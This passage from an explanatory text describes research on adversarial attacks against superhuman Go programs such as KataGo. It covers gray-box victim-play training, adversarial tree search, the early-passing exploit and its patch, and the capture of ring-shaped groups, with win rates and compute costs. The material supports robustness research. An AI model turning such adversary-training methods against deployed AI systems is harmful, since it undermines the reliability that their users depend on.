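| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

More search eventually helps, although with 5 or 10 visits a single stone produced a bad move in more games than with no search. The 68% success rate is the share of games in which the method found at least one error, not the share of altered positions in which KataGo fails. At 50 visits, the search for policy errors tried an average of about 90,000 altered positions per game. The sample is small, and 13 successes in 19 games give a 95% interval of about 43% to 87%. Fifty visits is also well below the roughly 128 at which Wang and colleagues rate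 a later KataGo network as superhuman.

Lan and colleagues also asked three amateur players, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, to check 100 randomly chosen examples. The players quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after longer discussion. They recognised every bad move by a network playing without search, but only 70% of the bad moves by programs with search. For the other 30%, the only evidence that the move is a mistake is the examiner's evaluation.

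The method also works in NoGo, a related game in which captures are illegal. Lan and colleagues found policy errors in 10 of 20 self-play games on a 9×9 board. NoGo has no human experts, so they used a traditional search program as the checker. Although this program had lost all 1,000 of its games against the program under test, it could still identify that program's mistakes.

### Could these positions arise in play?

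Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move could also win more easily, such as by making it resign.

Lan and colleagues found evidence for part of this objection: the networks rely heavily on the most recent move. In the example with E1, the network finds the right move even without search if the history lists White's real last move, at E3, as the latest one. Lan and colleagues then averaged the policy over two versions of the history that end in different moves. For KataGo without search, this reduced the policy errors found with one stone from 84% of games to 58%, and those found with up to two stones from 100% to 89%. The strange history therefore accounts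 for some of the failures, possibly more than these figures suggest, because half of the averaged policy still comes from the altered history.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer a program into the positions they found. They defend the method as a test of generalisation, arguing that a program with a general grasp of Go should find a decent move in any position, as people can. The positions are no use to someone who wants to beat KataGo in a game, but someone who enters a position by hand to analyse it may give the network an equally odd history and be misled by the same errors.

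### Weaknesses nobody suspects

After game 4 of the AlphaGo match, DeepMind's side said that "it's hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone", according to beSUCCESS. Human opponents and hand-built positions help, but they mostly reveal weaknesses that someone already suspects or happens to run into. Programmers tested ladders because every Go player knows them, and Lee found move 78 in the middle of a game he was losing.

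The search by Lan and colleagues covers far more positions than a person could, but it stays close to existing games and adds stones only where they should be harmless. It also misses any error that the examiner also makes, so it can easily miss a misjudgement that deeper search doesn't correct.

Go programs still misjudge ring-shaped groups when they search more deeply. These groups are very uncommon in normal play, and Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after training an adversary that exploited it.

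## Training an opponent to find the failures

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a particular version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary follows the normal rules, so it can only place stones or pass. It gets no reward for playing good Go in general, so if the easiest way to win is to reach a position that KataGo misjudges, training pushes it towards that position, even if no Go player has ever thought of it.

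### What the attacker can see

The attacker can enter any position into the victim's network and read its policy and value, but can't read its weights, the parameters learned in training. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has it. The victim stays frozen, so it doesn't learn from its losses.

KataGo's weights are public, but the attack did not use them. The same method could therefore work on a program whose owner keeps the weights secret.

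The frozen victim makes the problem much easier, because it repeats a mistake for as long as the adversary needs to learn how to provoke it. A person who kept losing in the same way would eventually try something else. Wang and colleagues still expected the search to be hard, because self-play should already have removed the weaknesses that are easy to find.

### Victim-play

In victim-play, unlike self-play, the adversary plays against the frozen victim and learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from the victim's turns, it would learn to imitate the victim, including the moves that lose. The rest of the training closely follows KataGo's:

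1. Give the adversary a network with random parameters, and choose an early, weak version of KataGo as the victim.
2. Let them play a batch of games. The adversary searches 600 visits per move, using a modified tree search that takes the victim's replies from the victim's network.
3. Train the adversary's network on its own turns.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, replace the victim with a stronger one.
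5. Repeat from step 2 until the adversary beats the final victim.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim's, and uses about a fiftieth of the computation per evaluation.

The adversary starts from a random network partly because copying the victim's network would require its weights, which the access rules don't allow. A random start also encourages exploration, because a copy of KataGo would already play in KataGo's style, and further training might only make it slightly better at that style.

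The drawback is that a random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent. If every result is a loss, the adversary can't learn from the results which moves were better. KataGo's additional training targets help because even a lost game shows who owned each point at the end. The adversary can therefore learn how stones and territory work before it wins a game.

### A ladder of victims

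Wang and colleagues also made the early games easier with a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong victims. They took older versions of the network, called checkpoints, from KataGo's public training history. The first successful adversary trained against six checkpoints, all playing without search, and moved on to the next whenever its win rate passed 50%.

A later adversary needed a much longer curriculum of 28 stages. In the first 11, its opponents progressed from a very early checkpoint to the strongest network, again without search. The other 17 kept the strongest network as the opponent and raised its search from 2 visits per move to 131,072. In these later stages, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before advancing.

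The last stages use most of the computation because the victim has to search at every turn. This adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of the number KataGo needed, but used about 14% of KataGo's training computation.

An adversary trained on a curriculum can also lose its ability to beat earlier opponents. For much of its training, the first adversary won more than 90% of its games against both the oldest and the newest checkpoints in its curriculum. As it continued to train against the newest, its win rate against the oldest fell to about 22%, even though the oldest is the weaker player. The adversary had specialised in the newest network's errors.

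### Searching with the victim's replies

Ordinary MCTS assumes that the opponent looks for the best reply, as judged by the program's own network. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is the same program. An adversary that searched this way would avoid any trap that has a good answer, even if its victim would never find it.

Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS) changes what happens when it is the victim's turn in the tree. On the adversary's turns, the search still uses the formula that balances average value against policy probability. On the victim's turns, it takes a reply from a model of the victim. The averages leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game has ended there. Wang and colleagues tested three versions:

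| Version | Assumption about the victim | Cost of each simulated reply |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | draws its move from its policy, without search | one evaluation of the victim's network |
| A-MCTS-S++ | the same, but averages the policy over rotated and mirrored boards | up to eight evaluations |
| A-MCTS-R | runs its own full search | as many visits as the victim uses |

The S in A-MCTS-S stands for "sample", and the R in A-MCTS-R stands for "recursive" because it runs a search inside the search. A-MCTS-S++ matches KataGo's default behaviour more closely because it averages over several orientations of the board, as KataGo does.

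An invented example shows how much the model of the victim matters. The adversary can play a quiet move or set a trap. The quiet move is worth −0.2 to the adversary, whatever the reply. The trap is worth −0.8 to the adversary if the victim defends against it and +0.9 if the victim ignores it. The adversary's network gives the defence a probability of 0.7, but the victim's network gives it 0.2.

Suppose the adversary's policy gives each of its two moves a probability of 0.5, and c is 1.1. The search first visits each move once, and each visit follows the move and one reply. In the ordinary search, the first reply to the trap is the defence, because the adversary's network prefers it, so the trap starts at −0.8. In A-MCTS-S, the reply is drawn at random from the victim's policy. Suppose that four out of five draws ignore the trap, as the probabilities suggest, and only the third is the defence.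 The first draw then ignores the trap, so the trap starts at +0.9.

For the third visit, the formula gives the quiet move the same score in both searches:

−0.2 + 1.1 · 0.5 · √2 / (1 + 1) ≈ 0.19

The trap scores −0.8 + 0.39 = −0.41 in the ordinary search and 0.9 + 0.39 = 1.29 in A-MCTS-S. The remaining visits go as follows, with the score of the quiet move before that of the trap:

| Visit | Ordinary scores | Ordinary search tries | A-MCTS-S scores | A-MCTS-S tries |
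|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19, −0.41 | quiet move | 0.19, 1.29 | trap, victim ignores it |
| 4 | 0.12, −0.32 | quiet move | 0.28, 1.22 | trap, victim defends |
| 5 | 0.08, −0.25 | quiet move | 0.35, 0.61 | trap, victim ignores it |
| 6 | 0.05, −0.19 | quiet move | 0.41, 0.72 | trap, victim ignores it |

After six visits, the ordinary search has tried the quiet move five times and the trap once, so it plays the quiet move. A-MCTS-S has tried the trap five times, with an average value of (4 · 0.9 − 0.8) / 5 = 0.56, and plays the trap. Both searches use the same adversary network.

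If the victim searches before it moves and always finds the defence, A-MCTS-S still predicts that it will ignore the trap four times out of five, so the adversary makes a bad move. A-MCTS-R would run the victim's search, find the defence and choose the quiet move.

That accuracy takes a lot of compute. Against a victim that uses a million visits per move, an adversary with 600 visits would need about 600 million victim visits to choose a single move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with A-MCTS-S and used the recursive version mainly to test how much a better model of the victim would help.

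A-MCTS-R can help even when the simulated victim searches much less than the real one. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, a later adversary lost nine, and a Go expert found that in five of those it had made a move that gave up a winning position. Wang and colleagues replayed those five decisions with A-MCTS-R. The adversary found the winning move in two of them with 10 simulated victim visits, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. Using 100 simulated visits each time adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than the victim's million. Five positions are too few to predict the gain in win rate, though. Wang and colleagues also propose training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim makes after searching. This would avoid the nested search but require access to the victim's weights.

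### Approximate best responses and exploitability

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method. They start from the best response, the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. Because the opponent's policy is fixed, finding the best response is a problem with only one decision-maker, and reinforcement learning can search for an approximate solution.

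Their program also trains with a tree search that queries the opponent's policy. In games with hidden cards, it also works out how likely each hidden hand is, given how the opponent has played. Go has no hidden information, so this step isn't needed. In Go, the search models the opponent as playing without search, as A-MCTS-S does, even when the real opponent uses 800 visits.

The purpose is to measure exploitability, and in Go the definition comes down to a short formula. Count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, use a komi that rules out draws, and let the opponent play each colour equally often. Under perfect play one colour always wins, so the average result is 0. If w* is the highest win rate that any opponent could achieve against the program, then

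exploitability = 2w* − 1

A perfect program has an exploitability of 0 and w* = 0.5, since its opponent wins only with the favoured colour. A program that the best opponent always beats has an exploitability of 1. If an adversary has win rate w, then w* is at least w and exploitability is at least 2w − 1, apart from the sampling error in w. A win rate of 65% gives a lower bound of 0.30, and 90% gives 0.80. Below 50% the bound is negative and so uninformative, because exploitability is never negative.

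Researchers can check how close an approximate best response comes to the exact one in small games, but not in full-size Go. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on simple card games and small maps of the board game Scotland Yard, against opponents that approximated perfect play but were deliberately left exploitable. It achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would.

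They then attacked two versions of AlphaZero in Go. One learned its value estimates from final results, the other from its own estimates 25 steps later. The version trained on final results was the weaker player, winning only 23.25% of its games against the other, but it was harder to exploit. The trained opponent won about 20% of its games against it and about 40% against the stronger version. Neither win rate is high enough for the formula to give a lower bound, so the comparison shows only which version was easier to beat with this attack.

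Timbers and colleagues got much better results by using a curriculum. They trained their adversary first against AlphaZero with one simulation (their term for a visit) per move, then raised the number in steps to 800, and report win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the graph as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues did not use older checkpoints as easier victims. Their AlphaZero was also a private copy that had never played KataGo or a human, so its strength is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues estimated it by comparison with three other players, and the results ranged from roughly the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman. The 65% result is therefore good evidence that a strong program with search was exploitable, but that program may not have been superhuman.

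### The first find: passing too early

The adversary that Wang, Gleave and colleagues first presented in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022) won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. This pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. The corresponding lower bound on exploitability is 0.998, almost the maximum.

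Training the adversary also took little computation. It used the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100 (an older data-centre graphics processor), or 0.13% of the computation used to train the victim. The adversary trained on about 92,000 games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

The adversary secures a small territory in one corner and leaves KataGo most of the board. It also scatters weak stones through KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture most of them. But KataGo passes before capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the weak stones still on the board.

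An invented 7×7 position illustrates the idea. KataGo is White (O) and the adversary is Black (X). It is White's move, and komi is 6.5.

```
7  . . . O . . .
6  . . O X O . .
5  . . . . . . .
4  O O O O O O O
3  X X X X X X X
2  . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g
```

The black stone on d6 is in atari and can't escape. Human players would agree that it is dead, which would give White 28 points plus komi against Black's 21. White could also remove any doubt by capturing the stone at d5 and win by 13.5 points.

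If both players pass instead, Tromp-Taylor scoring counts the board as it stands. The 17 empty points in the top three rows, which are White's entire territory, form one connected area that touches both White's stones and the dead black stone, so they count for neither player. White gets 10 points for its stones and 6.5 for komi. Black gets 8 for its stones and 14 for the empty points at the bottom, and wins by 5.5.

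Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo lost the 247 games in which it passed and won the three in which it didn't. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

The adversary's much smaller network predicted the scores of the same games with a typical error of under 2 points, compared with about 220 for KataGo's network. Neural networks can therefore evaluate these positions, but KataGo's had not learned to. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the positions were too different from those in KataGo's self-play games.

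Some very simple strategies also beat networks playing without search. A player that chose random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the strongest network, and an older checkpoint lost every game to a player that chose legal moves at random. But the wins against the strongest network usually depended on komi, and the simple players almost never beat it as Black. The pass-adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned something more effective than these simple strategies.

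A small amount of search protects KataGo from the pass-adversary. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15.3% with A-MCTS-S, because A-MCTS-S models KataGo as playing without search. With A-MCTS-R, the adversary won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. From 32 visits, it could no longer exploit KataGo. Giving the adversary more visits of its own did not help.

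### A quarrel over scoring rules

Many Go players thought the result was a misunderstanding. In an online discussion, *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, several commenters argued that KataGo had won these games by any rules that people use. They said the adversary's stones were dead, further moves would have gained nothing, and passing was normal. In their view, the researchers had scored the games under different rules from the ones KataGo was playing by.

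This objection is less serious because Wang and colleagues turned off KataGo's setting for passing early, which exists for the convenience of human opponents, and used rules from KataGo's own training. KataGo learns to play under many rule sets, not only human scoring, and its network receives the rules in force as input. Wu estimated that games under rules essentially like these made up between a few percent and 20% of the training data, depending on which differences one counts.

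Unlike plain Tromp-Taylor scoring, KataGo's training rules automatically remove dead stones in pass-alive territory, an area whose surrounding stones are safe even if their owner passes forever. A commenter took this to mean that KataGo would have won under its training rules. One of the paper's authors replied that the rule did not apply because KataGo's territory in the example games was not pass-alive, and the commenter checked the definition and withdrew the objection. White's territory in the 7×7 example is not pass-alive either, because Black could capture White's wall by filling the fifth row if White kept passing.

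The effect of search is stronger evidence against the objection. Under exactly the same rules, KataGo plays on instead of passing when a small search shows that two passes would end the game in a loss. If it were passing because it was playing by different rules, more visits would not change its move.

Other participants accepted this but questioned whether the weakness mattered. One argued that such positions may be too rare in self-play for the network to learn them, and that teaching it to recognise them might take capacity away from more useful skills. The network only has to suggest moves, which the search then checks. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), Wu called the result valid and potentially interesting for research on the robustness of machine learning. But Wu stressed that it applied only to strict computer scoring and to KataGo with little or no search,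 so it was of little practical interest to Go players.

Wu's assessment fits the evidence well. The pass-adversary exposed a real blind spot in the network but did not show that KataGo was vulnerable at the settings people normally use.

### The patch and its side effect

Wang and colleagues removed the weakness with a hand-written rule. The patched KataGo may pass only if it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. A second rule stops it from playing inside that territory, where it might otherwise fill its own eyes before it is allowed to pass.

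The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program without search, and all 1,600 in another test. This confirms that it had been winning only because KataGo passed. The patch did little harm to ordinary play. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move.

The patch also introduced a new weakness. In a seki, opposing groups share liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. At the end of a game, passing can therefore be the only good move. In one such position, the unpatched KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play, moves into the seki, and loses by 25.5.

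Wang and colleagues started an adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of a random network. This adversary learned to set up one seki after another against the patched program, but lost to the unpatched one. An adversary's starting point can therefore affect which weakness it finds.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the patch also helped the training by keeping new adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick, which fails as soon as the victim searches a little. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo, again starting from a random network, and the new adversary learned to win by capturing large ring-shaped groups.

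## The failure to judge ring-shaped groups

A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that loops back on itself and encloses other stones. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), KataGo seems to treat large cyclic groups as nearly indestructible, although an opponent can surround and capture them like any other group. The cyclic-adversary exploits this error. KataGo loses the stones during play, so the argument over scoring rules doesn't arise here.

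### The plan

Wang and colleagues describe a plan with three stages:

1. Set up a small group and let the victim surround it. The victim's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the victim defends.

The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. One player in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* got KataGo to abandon a large group but still lost the game.

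The inner group usually looks dead, since it can't make two eyes and the ring cuts it off from help. But it only needs to last until the attacker has filled the ring's liberties. In this invented example on a 9×9 board, Black (X) has the ring and it is Black's turn.

```
   start                Black defends        Black plays elsewhere
9  . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . .
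8  . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . X .
7  O O O O O O O . .    O O O O O O O . .    O O O O O O O . .
6  O X X X X X O . .    O X X X X X O . .    O . . . . . O . .
5  O X O O O X O . .    O X . . . X O . .    O . O O O . O . .
4  O X O . O X O . .    O X . X . X O . .    O . O . O . O . .
3  O X . O O X O . .    O X X . . X O . .    O . . O O . O . .
2  O X X X X X O . .    O X X X X X O . .    O . . . . . O . .
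1  O O O . . O O . .    O O O O . O O . .    O O O O O O O . .
   a b c d e f g h i    a b c d e f g h i    a b c d e f g h i
```

The ring's three liberties are c3, d1 and e1. The white group inside it has two, c3 and d4. If Black plays c3, the inner group is in atari. White can take only one of the ring's two remaining liberties, say d1, before Black plays d4 and captures seven stones. The ring then has room for two eyes.

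If Black plays elsewhere, for example at h8, White plays d1 and the ring can't be saved. Black can still put the inner group in atari by playing c3, but the ring then has only one liberty, e1, so White plays there and removes 17 stones. If Black plays e1 instead, White captures the ring at c3.

A person can work this out by counting to three, and the ring shape doesn't affect the count. Rings in real games are larger and have more liberties, so the last chance to defend comes earlier. They also need space. The adversary trained on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, but it set up rings, and won, only on boards of at least 12×12.

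### An annotated game

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur on the research team, analysed one game in detail. KataGo, with the passing patch, played Black and used 1,600 visits per move. A version of the adversary from slightly before the end of its training played White with 600 visits.

White's opening moves are strange and weak. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would also have a large advantage as Black.

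At move 20, White starts to build a group in one quarter of the board. Its eye space is a square of four points, which is too compact to divide into two eyes, so players normally count such a group as dead. White plays most of its other stones on the second and third lines, close to the edge, which leaves Black dominant in the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that Black's dominance there helps White later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in an area where it is already strong.

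At move 74, White starts using the "dead" stones to help encircle Black. Over more than 100 moves, it surrounds Black's stones in the top left, which have formed an isolated group that loops around White's.

At move 189, Black could still save this group and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine marks one point that would have saved it, but KataGo plays elsewhere and the group can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, White wins by 83.5 points.

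Wang and colleagues write that any human at KataGo's normal level would easily find a saving move, and that someone with only a few months' experience might too. Beginners learn early to check whether a surrounded group can make two eyes, connect to safety or win the capturing race. Black was also so far ahead that it could have played a protective move without losing its lead, even if the move was unnecessary.

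The group at move 189 was one stone short of a closed loop. Wang and colleagues think the network probably reacts to such a group as if it were a complete ring.

### Win rates and cost

The final version of the adversary, again with 600 visits per move, had these results against the strongest KataGo network of 2022:

| KataGo's search per move | Passing patch | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
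| none | yes | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| none | no | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | yes | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | no | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |

The games against the unpatched program show that the adversary, unlike the seki adversary, was not exploiting a side effect of the patch. Wang and colleagues also checked that it won none of its games against the patched program through early passing. A win rate of 97.3% means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least about 0.95, apart from sampling error.

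The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Wang and colleagues ran it as a bot on the KGS Go server for a month, and it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. It tends to win or lose by large margins against KataGo because it gives away most of the board to set up one capture. In the sample games in *Adversarial policies in Go* against the patched program at 4,096 visits, the adversary won by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost twice, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

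Training the adversary that found this weakness took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 109 times as much computation as training the pass-adversary. That is 14% of the 15,881 GPU-days that Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's training took. They based their estimate on the 6,730 GPU-days documented for an earlier stage of training, scaled up by the amount of training data. The later data probably took more computation to generate, so the adversary's true share may be below 14%.

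Much less training would have exposed the problem. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's training computation, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days (7.6%), it won 94%. The remaining training, much of it against victims with more search, raised the win rate at 4,096 visits by less than two percentage points.

### KataGo's confidence during the games

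KataGo usually gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the error of these estimates throughout the games with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. An estimate of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 whoever wins. If KataGo gives itself 99% and wins, the loss is 0.01, but if it then loses, the loss is 4.6.

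They averaged this loss over games at 4,096 visits and compared it with the loss in KataGo's games against itself. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's loss was unusually high for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is compatible with KataGo detecting the danger one move before the capture, because play often continues long after the capture.

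In some games the estimate changes back and forth before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives the figures for one game in which KataGo, playing White without the patch, used 4,096 visits:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---:|---:|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. There was a ko fight during these moves, and a ko can change who is winning from one move to the next. But the adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly, so at least some of the swings probably came from KataGo's misjudgement. Someone using KataGo to analyse this game could have got opposite answers two moves apart, both with near certainty.

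### How the attack developed

The adversary did not exploit ring-shaped groups from the start of its training. To trace how its play changed, a Go expert on the team studied games sampled at roughly every 10% of its 545 million training steps. Each sample had five games against each of four victims: an early KataGo checkpoint, a middle one and the strongest network, all without search, and the strongest network with 4,096 visits. Each of the adversary's wins came from an important capture that KataGo had misjudged.

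Early in training, the adversary learned to beat the early checkpoint but had little success against the others. The expert could not find a consistent strategy in these games. KataGo's early networks made liberty errors in many different positions, often just before the capture.

At around 220 million steps, the adversary won consistently against the middle checkpoint and the strongest network without search. It now let the victim build one huge group with few liberties and surrounded it with kos and single stones in atari. Often the victim then filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, and the adversary captured the whole group on the next move. Some of these groups were rings, but most were not. The attack almost never worked at 4,096 visits, since even a modest search can find a capture one move away.

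At the same time, the adversary began to lose more often to the early checkpoint. Wang and colleagues don't think this weaker network evaluated the positions any better. It made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, such as capturing the stones in atari, and some of these happened to save the large group. Human beginners often do this too, because they can't tell when a defence is necessary. KataGo's later networks had learned not to make unnecessary defensive moves, which normally makes them stronger but left them more exposed to the adversary.

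From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly used ring attacks. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, probably because its traps were too short. Wang and colleagues measure a trap's length in *moves to capture*, the number of moves from the victim's last chance to win until the ring is captured. Successful attacks at 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves to capture, and many of the adversary's traps at this stage were shorter. Late in training, it learned to make the capture inevitable more moves in advance, so KataGo had to search more deeply to see the danger in time.

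When the first ring games were published, the adversary won 72.6% of its games against KataGo at 2,048 visits. A player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* thought "reliably" was too strong a word for that rate. The final version won over 95% of its games at 4,096 visits. Gleave and colleagues report that once the adversary could beat KataGo at that level of search, it needed only a little more training data to beat each stronger opponent.

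### The games the adversary lost

The expert also examined ten games that an earlier version of the adversary had lost to the patched KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had set up the dangerous kind of position, a ring or a ring with one stone missing, but still lost.

In four of the games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately, or on its next turn with correct play, but let KataGo save the ring. This happened partly because the adversary modelled KataGo as playing without search and so did not expect it to defend. A-MCTS-R finds the right move in some of these positions. The adversary may also misjudge some rings itself, or be too weak at Go to complete the capture.

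In the other six games, KataGo broke the encirclement before the adversary had a clear chance to capture the ring. It either captured some of the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another of its groups. KataGo may have detected the danger, but most of these moves were also ordinary ways to finish a game with a large lead. The adversary's losses are therefore only weak evidence that KataGo sometimes judges rings correctly.

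### What was known before

Some Go programmers knew about the weakness before the adversary exposed it. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, Wu recalls that the problem with rings was first noticed in about 2020 or 2021. At the time, Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo, another reproduction of AlphaZero, and found the same misjudgements in all of them. Wu suspects that such networks count the same liberties of a ring several times.

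A familiar example was the two-headed dragon, a ring that lives with two false eyes. Wu describes it in *Ars Technica article about go* as a frequent source of errors. A false eye is an empty point that some of the surrounding stones need for their connection, so the opponent can usually force the owner to fill it. In a ring, those stones are also connected around the rest of the ring, so the owner never has to fill the point and the group can live. A program can therefore mistake a living ring for a dead one, as well as treat a dead ring as safe.

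Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of natural games contain a large ring-shaped group that is not already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

The new discovery was that an opponent could create these positions on purpose and win with them almost every time, without repeating an exact sequence of moves. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to analyse their games, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

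## How far deeper search corrects the misjudgement

A search without limits would never misjudge a ring, because it would follow every line to the end of the game, where the rules rather than the network's estimate determine the result. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) restate the supporting theoretical result in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*: the most widely used form of MCTS finds the best move in the limit. But nobody can search a full board that thoroughly, so the practical question is how much a feasible search helps.

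### Millions of visits per move

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against KataGo with up to ten million visits per move, while the adversary stayed at 600. The times below assume 6,500 visits per second, the speed one user reports in the forum thread *KataGo speeds of different hardwares* for an RTX 4070 gaming graphics card running a newer network.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games | Time per move |
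|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 | 0.6 seconds |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 | 2.6 minutes |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 | 26 minutes |

The fall from 97% to 72% is too large to be chance, but it took about 2,400 times as much search. Wang and colleagues estimate that ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, KataGo would need about a week to play its half of a 334-move game, which is as long as one of the games in *Adversarial policies in Go*. ELF OpenGo used only 80,000 visits per move when it beat four leading professionals.

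To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the ten-million-visit searches on 1,024 parallel threads. For the same number of visits, more threads tend to make a program weaker, because each thread chooses its line before the results from the others are available. A single-threaded search of ten million visits might therefore do somewhat better than the search behind the 72% figure, but it would take far longer.

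### Searching the lost positions again

To test whether KataGo judges a particular ring correctly, which win rates don't show, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, Pelrine found the last position in which KataGo could still win, choosing positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. KataGo then searched these positions again with more visits.

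They ran the same test on six short traps, in which the capture came three moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In the table, an inconclusive move postpones the decision, typically by making a threat the opponent has to answer.

| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Inconclusive | Losing move | Six short traps: winning move |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
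| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

At 500,000 visits, KataGo solves eight of the ten positions and five of the six short traps. It still fails to solve the sixth trap at one million visits but solves it at 2.5 million. More visits don't always improve its choice of move. In one of the ten positions, KataGo finds the winning move at 50,000 visits, switches to an inconclusive one at 100,000, and returns to the winning move at 250,000.

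All of these positions come from games that KataGo lost, so the zeros in the first row result from how the positions were selected. The test measures what share of known failures more search corrects. With only ten positions, the 95% interval for that share runs from 44% to 97%.

The results were much worse for positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits to find the saving move in five of these positions, and it chose a losing move in all five. Each of these searches would take about 43 hours at 6,500 visits per second. With only five positions tested, a billion visits might still solve up to about half of such positions (the interval reaches 52%), but that would be a low success rate for such long searches.

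### Longer traps

The million-visit positions may be harder because the capture becomes unavoidable earlier. The number of moves to capture gives a rough measure of how far ahead the search has to look. Wang and colleagues counted the moves in the fastest capture, plus any delaying moves that KataGo actually played. They left out other possible delays, since the search may have discarded these at once.

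They compared 25 randomly chosen wins by the earlier adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits with 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo at ten million visits. They replaced one game because it involved a very complicated triple ko. The average trap length rose from 6.36 moves to 8.36, with standard deviations of 2.87 and 2.69, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. The traps probably got longer, but the sample is too small to estimate the increase precisely.

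If a search had to consider five moves at every turn, looking two moves further would take 25 times as many visits.

Wang and colleagues think the adversary learned to choose longer traps later in its training, when its victims searched more. The traps could also be longer because the sample includes only games the adversary won. If deep search catches the short traps, the remaining ones will be longer on average even if the adversary hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues consider this effect too small to matter, since the adversary still won about three quarters of its games.

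That seems too quick. Six of the 25 games at 1,600 visits had three moves to capture, while none of the games at ten million had fewer than five. Without those six games, the average at 1,600 visits would be

(25 · 6.36 − 6 · 3) / 19 ≈ 7.4

which is already about half of the increase. The adversary probably did learn to set longer traps, but these figures can't separate its learning from the filtering.

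### Why the right move comes late

Suppose KataGo has a saving move that its policy rates at one in a thousand, and the search assumes that this move is worth 0.2 less than its current favourite. With c = 1, and ignoring the favourite's own small bonus, the selection formula first tries the saving move when

0.001 · √N = 0.2, so N = 200² = 40,000

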